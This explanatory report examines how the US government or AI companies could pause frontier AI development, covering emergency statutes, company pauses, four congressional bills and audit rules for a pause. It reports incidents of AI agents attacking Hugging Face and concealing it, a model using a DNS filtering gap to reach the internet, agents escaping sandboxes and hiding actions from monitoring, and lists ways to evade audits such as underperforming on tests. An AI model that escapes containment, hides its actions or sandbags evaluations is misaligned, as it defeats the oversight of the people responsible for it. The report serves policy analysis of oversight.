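The letter worked at once as a brake on release. It did not forbid Anthropic to train models, but for two weeks the company's foreign staff could not lawfully use Mythos 5 without a licence. This restriction may have been the part of the order on the firmest legal ground, because an employee who handles a model's parameters has access to the technology itself. A government could use export law to slow a company down by keeping foreign researchers away from its newest models. This would be a crude method, because the company's American staff could continue working and the company could rearrange its teams.

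Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an essay by Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, who argues that officials can do a great deal to control frontier AI on national-security grounds, but that the law gives them no clear test for when they may do so. That should worry supporters of a pause as well as opponents, because an official who can switch off a model without giving public reasons can also switch it back on without explanation, or single out a company for political reasons. Some people suspected political targeting in June because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models.

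### Could emergency powers support a pause?

The AI Futures Project believes that the government could "already require US companies to pace frontier AI development today", with little preparation. A reader replied in the comments on its proposals, "There is no law that lets anyone do this," and added that officials would have to fall back on one of two emergency statutes, the Defense Production Act or the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA).

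Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let presidents direct private industry for national defence. Its main powers are in Title I, and Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes two of them in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. The first lets the president make companies fill government orders first, a power agencies use routinely. The second lets him compel companies to accept contracts and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires.

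As written, this second power seems to cover the AI Futures Project's version of a pause, in which companies would have to use all their computing to serve outside customers. Data centres are facilities, and the president would be allocating their use. The reader objected that the Act exists to make factories produce more, and that using it to make data centres produce less would reverse its purpose. But during the Korean War, the government used it to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production, which left civilian manufacturers with less.

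But that rationing sent metal to a war, whereas a pause would take computing away from training without any comparable military need for it elsewhere. The government's best argument might be that it was moving chips from training to cyberdefence, which a judge could easily conclude was a pretext. Presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have few precedents. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court has used against Trump's emergency tariffs, judges are sceptical when the executive claims vast powers from vague wording. Rozenshtein thinks a demand therefore becomes harder to defend the further it goes beyond priority access to an existing product.

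Other lawyers doubt that the president could impose even much smaller demands. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) concluded that the Defense Production Act was an unlikely basis for making companies submit models for testing before release, and that IEEPA and the Communications Act of 1934 would need readings so stretched that courts would probably reject them. President Joe Biden did use the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make companies report on their training runs and safety tests. He relied on Title VII of the Act, which lets the government collect information from industry. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, argues that even this exceeded his authority. Trump rescinded Biden's order in 2025. The Center for American Progress's *The White House Chapter* is more hopeful about both emergency statutes, but says only that the government could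 use them to "potentially address" the challenges of AI. The Defense Production Act is even less likely to support a compulsory halt than compulsory testing.

IEEPA is an even worse fit. It covers foreign transactions and foreign interests in property, and training a model in the United States on an American company's own chips may involve neither. It also bars controls on "informational materials", which might include the text a model generates.

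Another weakness of the Defense Production Act is that its powers lapse unless Congress renews them. When Rozenshtein wrote in February 2026, the latest extension ran only to September. A pause order issued now would depend on a later renewal, and a pause lasting several years might need more than one. Presidents have still used the Act more and more widely. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that administrations of both parties have made it a general tool for intervening in the economy.

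A threat to use the Act can also work even if the legal case is weak. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke it against Anthropic, which was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He wanted fewer restrictions on AI, but the same threat could be used to impose more. Companies depend on the government for contracts and goodwill. On the day in June that the Commerce Department relaxed its order, another developer announced that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request.

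The AI Futures Project is therefore right about what the government could do for a few weeks. The reader estimated that turning a new bill into an enforceable rule would take four to six years, including one or two years of public consultation on the rule. The June letter involved none of those steps. Another reader pointed out that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the attacks of September 2001. But the critics are right about a longer halt to training, which would need a new law. No existing statute mentions frontier training runs, and a pause lasting months would give companies time to sue and a judge time to suspend it.

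### A promise that Anthropic withdrew

Companies can stop their own work without any of these legal problems, and some have promised to do so if it becomes too dangerous. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle the risks of its models, used to commit it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version, effective 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

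The change follows from the competitive problem that supporters of legal brakes describe, but it makes the promise empty. The leading companies are usually close together, so the condition would rule out a pause just when competition makes people cut corners.

Anthropic stopped some work later that year, though no pledge required it to. After its models broke into outside organisations during misconfigured tests, the company halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

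### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

OpenAI's two pauses, both partial, are the best evidence so far of what a halt inside a frontier company looks like.

The first followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the work piece by piece to decide what could safely restart. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

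Customers would not have noticed OpenAI's partial pause. In *Pacing our model development*, the company's policy team stressed that it was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". OpenAI moved safety research to its new, more secure systems first, so some of that work could restart while riskier projects waited. This suggests that a company can separate the work it wants to stop from the work it wants to continue, which any legal pause would have to require.

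OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models under the new safeguards used about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. Experts told Fortune that investigating the July attack had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Neither figure includes OpenAI's losses from delaying its research, which were probably larger.

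The second pause was shorter and broader. On 20 September, an internal model was trying to identify someone mentioned in a blog post. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used the gap to consult a chatbot outside OpenAI. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But an automatic shutdown that staff expected did not happen, and the run continued for about another two and a half hours. Under rules OpenAI had announced in August, staff were supposed to pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes.

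OpenAI then suspended both reinforcement learning and internal inference for its frontier models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped their isolated environments and reached the live internet, and the company fixed the weaknesses they had used. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI restarted both on 1 October, after 11 days.

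These episodes are strong evidence that a frontier company is technically able to stop. OpenAI switched off reinforcement learning and most internal use of its best models, kept its products running, and later restarted what it had paused. The episodes also show that companies need to practise stopping, since in September one run continued for hours after its alarm went off. A government that ordered a halt would want to check beforehand that the company could carry it out.

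OpenAI's two pauses are much weaker evidence that a company would stop for long. Both dealt with security problems that its engineers could fix in days or weeks, and fixing them was in the company's own interest. Nobody has yet seen a leading company hold back for six months because it couldn't tell whether its models were aligned, while its rivals carried on.

### Who decides when a company's pause ends

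OpenAI chose when to stop, what to fix and when the fixes were good enough. It announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after the event, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, published a review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

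OpenAI's general promise has the same weakness. The company says its responses to unacceptable risks will include "slowing or stopping our development or deployment" of systems it finds it cannot sufficiently safeguard, but it decides which risks are unacceptable and which safeguards are sufficient. Outside evaluators can check some of its judgements, but only while OpenAI gives them access. One reader of the AI Futures Project's proposals contrasted this with banking, where examiners have a legal right of access and can arrive unannounced.

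Companies have at least been willing to hold back products. In late September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. This costly decision suggests that OpenAI's testing had some influence over its business. But a model that exceeds its limits is also a poor product, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to shelve it. Shelving a release also does not by itself stop a company from using the model internally or training its successor.

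The White House then tried to get companies to commit to such restraint together. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Auditors could make it harder for a company to hide a failed safeguard. But the accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". If an auditor found that a training run was dangerous, nobody could use the accord to force the company to stop it.

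## Bills that would let the US government pause or ban development

A halt lasting months would need a new law, and members of Congress have proposed several. Four of their bills run from a compulsory off switch to an outright ban:

- The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would make companies keep the means to shut their models down. The government could order them to use it after a serious incident.
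- The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), S. 2938, would forbid developers to release very large models unless they took part in federal testing.
- The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk".
- *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written rules for it.

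Another bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), is aimed at data centres instead of models.

An example shows the differences. Suppose a company that already sells popular AI products has trained a new model using 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The model can do much of the company's research, and the company plans to use it only internally. No current law would clearly prevent that.

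| | AI Kill Switch Act | Risk Evaluation Act | FRONTIER Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious incident has happened | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk from a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | The law takes effect (threshold reportedly 10²⁵ FLOP) |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Nobody; the bar on release is automatic | Secretary of Commerce | Congress starts the pause; a new department ends it |
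| What stops | Running the model, or access to it | Release by a developer that stays out of testing | Development, release or internal use of a named model | Advanced AI development; superintelligence for good |
| How it restarts | No terms | The developer joins the testing | Orders lapse after 45 or 90 days; the longer kind is renewable | The department has rules and a review process |
| Appeal | Reconsideration within five days, then a federal appeals court | No special route | Hearing at the Commerce Department, then federal court | Absent from the sponsors' summary |
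| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | At least $1 million a day | Up to $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison if wilful | Up to 20 years in prison; forced closure of the company |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced this bill on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). OpenAI had admitted two days earlier that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but the printed draft dates from 13 July, before the attack was public.

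The bill would apply to companies that offer a large model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. They would need to be able to stop the model running, cut off its users and shut it down entirely. In a statement quoted by Computer Weekly, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a Washington non-profit, argued that no law now guarantees that companies can do this. In September, an automatic shutdown that OpenAI staff were relying on didn't happen, which supports his argument.

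The bill would let the government order a shutdown only after a "covered incident". This includes a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage. It also includes "loss of control", which the bill defines broadly enough to cover a model that changes its own safety restrictions without permission. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so a minor lapse shouldn't shut down a whole service.

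The bill doesn't count incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack began in a test, so OpenAI could have argued that the bill didn't apply. The government would have had a good reply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company's lawyers would use that gap to argue that the incident was excluded.

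The new model in the example is probably large enough to be covered, because the bill applies to systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at cloud prices. On the European Commission's figures for the H100 chip, 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 112 million chip-hours, which would cost more than $100 million at any price above roughly 90 cents per chip-hour. It is less clear whether the bill covers a model the company keeps to itself. A company is covered because of a model it offers to others, but the duty to maintain an off switch applies to "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could include its unreleased models. Even if it does, the company could start using the model at once and continue until something went wrong. The listed powers also apply only to running a model, not to training one.

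### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938 in September 2025. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, and developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would have to take part. They would have to hand over a model's code, training data and parameters on request.

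The bill sets no standard that a model must meet before release, although it is often described as requiring federal evaluation first. Officials would give the developer a report on the risks they found, and a developer that had cooperated fully could release the model anyway. The department would use the information to develop a plan for permanent regulation, which it would send to Congress within 360 days and update every year. The options the department would study include nationalising AI development.

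A *Review* (2025) on the blog Chemical Facility Security News points out that the bill provides no new funding, and calls the duty to supply information, backed by fines, a "de facto regulatory scheme" certain to grow into active regulation. Together, these points suggest that the bill could delay releases by accident. Developers can't take part if the programme doesn't exist yet or has too few staff to test their models, and the bill doesn't say whether they may release those models while they wait.

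The company in the example would have to let the department test its new model for the ability to automate AI development. But the ban on release covers only access "outside the custody of the developer", so the company could lawfully have the model start building its own successor even if officials concluded that it was able to.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the mildest of these bills that could clearly stop development itself. Its lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. This section describes the July 2026 text, which was rewritten in November.

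Most of the bill concerns routine oversight. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it, and report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use. The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. This organisation would judge whether the framework itself was good enough. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

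The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading control. The bill defines "imminent" broadly, as "present or impending", so an official could call a risk present if it is foreseeable today. A court might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and demand evidence that harm was close.

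An order would work like this if the company fought it:

1. On day 0 the Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem.
2. By day 10 the company applies for a hearing, in which the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order.
3. By day 40 the Secretary rules on the application.
4. By day 45 the provisional order lapses, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order based on written findings.
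5. A final order issued on day 45 lapses on day 135. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a fresh finding on each occasion.

Only a final order can be challenged in court on ordinary grounds, so a company might lose six weeks before a judge considered whether the evidence justified the order. But every order must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once they are met.

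In the example, the company would have to report any catastrophic risk from its internal use of the model. But skill at AI research is not on the list of dangers, so to issue an order, the Secretary would have to show that a model doing this work was likely to escape control and cause mass harm, which experts disagree about. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so the company couldn't avoid it by using the suspended model's work to train a successor.

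Policy Gradients, a publication of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill. It argues that the bill draws on private specialists' expertise, avoids fixing technical standards in law, and lets the department step in only when a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

Someone who wants a general pause would find three features less attractive. First, every order has to name a developer and its models, so stopping all frontier development would take a separate finding for each company. That finding would be hard to make against a company whose own model had done nothing alarming.

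The bill would also make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A president could no longer try to use the Defense Production Act on that ground. Companies would gain some protection from surprises like the June export letter to Anthropic, although an official might still justify such an order as a matter of foreign access.

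Finally, the department could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, developers will be able to build equally capable models below the threshold, and only Congress could bring those models under the law.

Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. The word "new" leaves it unclear whether laws already passed would survive. The sponsors evidently think they would not, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois acts as the clause's targets. The section would also bar states from requiring developers to get an outsider's approval before training. An outright state ban on training does not fit clearly into any of the three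 categories, so the clause might override a state licensing requirement but leave a state ban in force.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence. In a statement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, he argues that it is irresponsible to let companies build more advanced products when their own leaders admit to losing control of them.

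This is the only one of the four bills that would pause development without waiting for an incident or an official's finding. Work on advanced AI would stop when the law took effect and could resume once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before deploying it publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The ban on superintelligence would remain, and the department would supervise the destruction of any that was built.

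The bill's penalties include up to 20 years in prison for individuals, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains that they would have to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. A company could not accept its own dissolution as a cost of winning the race, as it might a fine of a few million dollars a day.

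The company in the example would almost certainly have to stop. Its model, at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is 20 times the reported threshold. The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. In a press release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar said the bill would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", which is what the company wants to use its model for.

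Employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Steinhauser, who campaigns on AI risk and backs the Kill Switch Act, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that people inside and outside the industry object to a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. The bill would make such an agreement a goal of US policy, but the US pause would begin without one.

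### Can a law define superintelligence before it exists?

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of artificial superintelligence within three weeks. Their summary of 3 September defined it as AI that exhibits, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The press release of 23 September describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". Both versions add a second test of whether a system has the capabilities to disempower humanity.

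The first wording might have outlawed products that millions of people use, because current models arguably match people in a broad range of tasks, including programming, translation and much of mathematics. The later wording sets a higher threshold, which the model in the example might not reach, since a system can be excellent at AI research and still be worse than people in most other fields. Such a model would still be among the most worrying, because it could help build a system that did meet the definition.

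Neither wording specifies which humans to compare the AI with. A system might exceed the average adult in most domains years before it exceeds the best specialists. A court would also have to decide what counts as a domain, and whether a model that outperforms humans in 60% of domains but fails badly in the rest has exceeded human performance.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has a narrower definition, covering only systems that act autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people across most domains, and might be able to change themselves in ways that could plausibly escape human control. Officials would use that definition only to decide what to study, so vague wording would do much less harm than in a criminal law.

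The sponsors' definition also has the weakness of any capability trigger, which is that a developer whose tests showed that its new model was superintelligent would already have built what the law forbids. The second test is worse in this respect, because no one can safely check whether a system could overthrow the government.

Lawmakers have banned things that did not yet exist. Several American states prohibit human reproductive cloning, although no one is known to have cloned a person. But those laws generally describe a procedure, such as transferring the nucleus of a human cell into an egg, so scientists know whether they are doing it. A law on superintelligence could likewise forbid training above a certain size without permission, or letting AI systems design their successors unsupervised. The compute threshold and the precursor list bring the bill closer to this approach. But the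 list includes some abilities that models already have. Models have deceived people in tests, and the Hugging Face agents concealed a cyberattack from their developer for days. If the final wording is too loose, the ban on precursors could matter more than the ban on superintelligence.

### A pause that waits for a department

The Sanders–Casar pause ends when the department is ready, which could take a long time. Congress would have to fund the department, and the Senate would have to confirm the president's nominee to lead it. The department would then have to recruit experts who can earn far more at AI companies. It would also have to propose rules, consider public comments and defend the final rules in court. The reader of the AI Futures Project's proposals estimated that turning a bill into an enforceable rule would take four to six years, without assuming that the agency had to be created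 first.

A president who wanted to make the pause permanent might leave the department unstaffed. Companies could sue over unreasonable delay, but judges rarely write an agency's rules for it and usually give it more time. A court that struck down inadequate rules might also unintentionally revive the pause.

The opposite danger seems more likely under President Trump, who opposes a slowdown. His appointees could open the department quickly, publish a few pages of undemanding rules and declare the "clear rules" condition met. Under this clause, a pause could therefore last many years or a few months, depending on who is president.

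Congress could narrow that range by setting minimum contents for the rules and a deadline for writing them, and by specifying what happens if the department misses it. Companies would have a reason to obstruct the department if the pause lapsed at the deadline, and opponents of AI would have one if it continued. The FRONTIER Act handles this better for individual models, since its orders lapse unless an official makes a new case for them.

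### The gain-of-function funding pause

The United States has at least once stopped a field of research until it had rules for it. Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals, to study how dangerous strains might arise. In October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House announced a pause in new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS. It set no end date but said the pause would last until the government had a policy for weighing the risks.

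That took 38 months. An advisory board delivered its recommendations in May 2016, the White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing proposals. The pause initially affected 21 projects, but NIH let 10 continue because some of the work turned out to be less risky or more useful to public health than the broad wording implied.

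The episode is encouraging for supporters of a pause because the government wrote rules and let the research resume, which shows that a pause without a fixed end need not be permanent. The time it took is discouraging. NIH needed more than three years, even though it already existed, had expert staff and was dealing with about 20 projects. If the compute required for a given capability kept falling 3-fold a year, the slower of the earlier estimates, it would fall about 30-fold in that time. A foreign developer could then match the model in the example with less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

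The government could also stop that research much more easily because it was funding the work, and it withheld the money. Scientists with private funding could lawfully continue, though the White House asked them to stop as well. Frontier AI companies don't depend on research grants, so Congress would have to forbid their work outright, which raises constitutional questions that a funding pause mostly avoids.

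### Free speech

American courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not require a licence to export encryption source code. It saw the licence as a prior restraint, a rule that blocks speech in advance. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules in the meantime. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

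A pause on training probably looks more like the DVD case. Running thousands of chips for three months is an industrial activity, and the government would be stopping it because of the danger of the resulting system. Judges would then ask whether the government had an important interest and restricted no more speech than necessary. Preventing mass deaths is plainly important, so the argument would be about how broad the law was. An order under the FRONTIER Act, limited to one model and backed by written findings, would be easier to defend than a halt to all advanced development.

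Companies would reply that a language model exists to produce text, and that stopping it because of what people might learn from it is censorship. Courts haven't settled how far the Constitution protects such text. In May 2025, in an early ruling in a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

A law that restricted scientific papers would run into much more trouble. Better algorithms can spread through published articles, so anyone who wanted a ban to last would be tempted to restrict publication too. The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act mention development and deployment, not publication, but they also want to punish attempts to "circumvent" the pause. If a prosecutor applied that word to a researcher who posted a new training method, the case would resemble *United States v. The Progressive* (1979).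 In that case, the government had a specific statute on nuclear secrets, and a judge temporarily stopped a magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government gave up after other people published similar information.

### Due process and property

The Constitution also requires criminal laws to be clear enough for people to know what they forbid. The strictest bill could fail this test because of its definition. An engineer facing 20 years in prison would argue that no reasonable person could tell in advance whether a training run would produce something better than humans in "most domains". Congress could improve the law's chances by punishing only people who knowingly exceed a measurable limit. A compute threshold has an advantage here, however poorly it tracks danger, because a company can calculate beforehand whether a training run will exceed it.

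Emergency orders have stronger legal support. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal officials close a mine immediately, without a hearing, if it put the public in immediate danger. The owners could get a quick review afterwards, and the law gave officials a reasonably objective standard. The Kill Switch Act is similar, with a decision due within five days of a company's petition. The FRONTIER Act is more vulnerable to a legal challenge, because its hearing can take more than a month and companies can bring only constitutional claims to court during that time. A court might still accept the delay if it thought the danger was grave enough.

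The Kill Switch Act has a different weakness, which is that its fines may violate the right to a jury trial. The Secretary of Homeland Security would impose fines of up to $20 million a day after a hearing that need not be held in court. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury when the regulator seeks civil penalties. How far that reasoning extends to newer kinds of regulation is uncertain, but a company facing such a fine would certainly raise the argument in court. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the attorney general would have to sue for penalties in a federal court.

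Companies might also demand compensation for idle chips and lost revenue, arguing that the government had taken their property. They would probably lose if the pause were temporary. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. It added that any halt of more than a year may well deserve special scepticism, which is another reason for supporters to put an end date in the law.

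### What happens to the bills in January 2027

None of the bills has become law, so none has been tested in court. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no floor debate on it. In September 2026, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, citing AI agents that had escaped controlled environments, as ExecutiveGov reported in *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Associated Press considered the Sanders–Casar bill unlikely to pass in a Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

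The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill that has not become law by then expires. Sponsors can introduce the same text in the new Congress, but it gets a new number and goes back to committee. They can also revise the text, so the thresholds, deadlines and definitions described here may change.

Democrats will control both chambers after the November midterms, which should help bills with Democratic sponsors get hearings. But Trump can veto whatever Congress passes, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to reach the two-thirds of each chamber required to override him. The two House bills with sponsors from both parties therefore look most likely to become law. The Sanders–Casar bill was introduced without a Republican sponsor.

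## How a pause would work inside an AI company

Any law that stops "development" has to define which of a company's activities count as development. A frontier developer uses its chips to answer customers' questions, train new models, run experiments, generate training data and test for dangers. Some of this work could continue during a pause, so inspectors would need a way to tell it from the work that had to stop.

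In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested four rules for a pause inside an AI company. It recommends starting with the simplest and moving towards those that are harder to run well, but choosing only one of the middle two.

| Rule | What auditors would check | How a company might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| All computing serves outside customers | Whether any chips are doing other work | Stockpiling training data beforehand; buying AI-generated data |
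| Minimum shares for customers and for published safety research | How the company divides its computing, and whether it publishes the safety work | Labelling capability work as safety research |
| AI research uses only models at least nine months old | Which model does which task | Disputing when training ended; disguising research as other work |
| A ceiling on assessed risk | The company's safeguards, plans and test results | Putting pressure on assessors; underperforming on tests |

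### Serving only outside customers

The simplest rule is in effect a pause. A company could use its chips only to serve customers and would leave the rest idle. It would have to end its training runs, reinforcement learning and experiments. It would also have to stop running models for its own staff, which no current law clearly requires. Researchers could still devise better algorithms, but they couldn't test them at scale.

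The AI Futures Project would give government or independent auditors much the same access as trusted employees. The auditors would check that what a company calls customer work really comes from customers, perhaps by comparing records of what the chips were doing with customers' bills. The group thinks that staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough if the penalties were sufficiently harsh. This rule is probably the easiest of the rules to audit, because any training run violates it.

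Stockpiled training data would let a company advance quickly once the pause ended. During the pause, an outside firm could use the company's computing to make more data for it, and would look like an ordinary customer in the records. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on their customers' data. Auditors could find the contract and payment for a purchase. They would have more trouble catching a company that trained on its own customer logs, because the logs never leave its systems and the training might not happen until after the pause.

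Taken literally, the rule would also stop safety research that needs computing. The group would like to allow such research during a pause, but expects regulators to have trouble telling it from other work.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's proposals asked how they would apply to start-ups such as Safe Superintelligence. A start-up without a product has no customers to serve, so it would have to rent out its chips or leave them idle while a rival with a popular chatbot kept earning money.

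### Dividing up the computing

A government could let some training resume by setting minimum shares of computing that companies must devote to other uses. The AI Futures Project suggests at least 70% for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that the companies publish. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable.

Suppose a company has 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. With all of them, it could train the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example in about 8 days. With only the 5,000 chips the rule allows for this work, all devoted to that model, training would take about 168 days. A training run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than two and a half years instead of about 47 days. The company would slow down a great deal but wouldn't have to stop. Because the limits are percentages, though, it could double the computing it uses for capabilities by doubling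 its chips. The group wants the government to measure models' capabilities and adjust the percentages in response.

Some safety research also makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that the 25% of computing spent on safety would help capabilities as much as another 5% spent on them directly, which brings the effective total for capabilities to 10%. This is equivalent to a fifth of the safety computing also advancing capabilities. If half of it did, the total would be 17.5%.

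The group ran the 10% figure through its AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress. The group assumed the rule would begin when the automated coder arrives, and used two members' median estimates for the speed of progress without a rule. It concluded that fixed shares would add most of their extra time while models are still relatively weak. This is a forecast about a stage that AI hasn't reached, and the spillover figure is only an assumption.

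Companies could also cheat by labelling capability work as safety research, and even honest researchers would often disagree about the label. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and more useful. The AI Futures Project would avoid this dispute by requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code from their safety computing. A company that used this computing for a breakthrough in capabilities would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. Auditors would mainly have to check that companies had published their work.

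A company might keep its best code out of experiments that it has to publish, and it would then learn less about its real systems from the safety research. Companies could withhold some code, such as anything that revealed a model's architecture, and researchers could ask auditors for further exceptions. The group would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capabilities. Once the arrangement was producing safety research without much capability progress, the government would raise the minimum to 25%.

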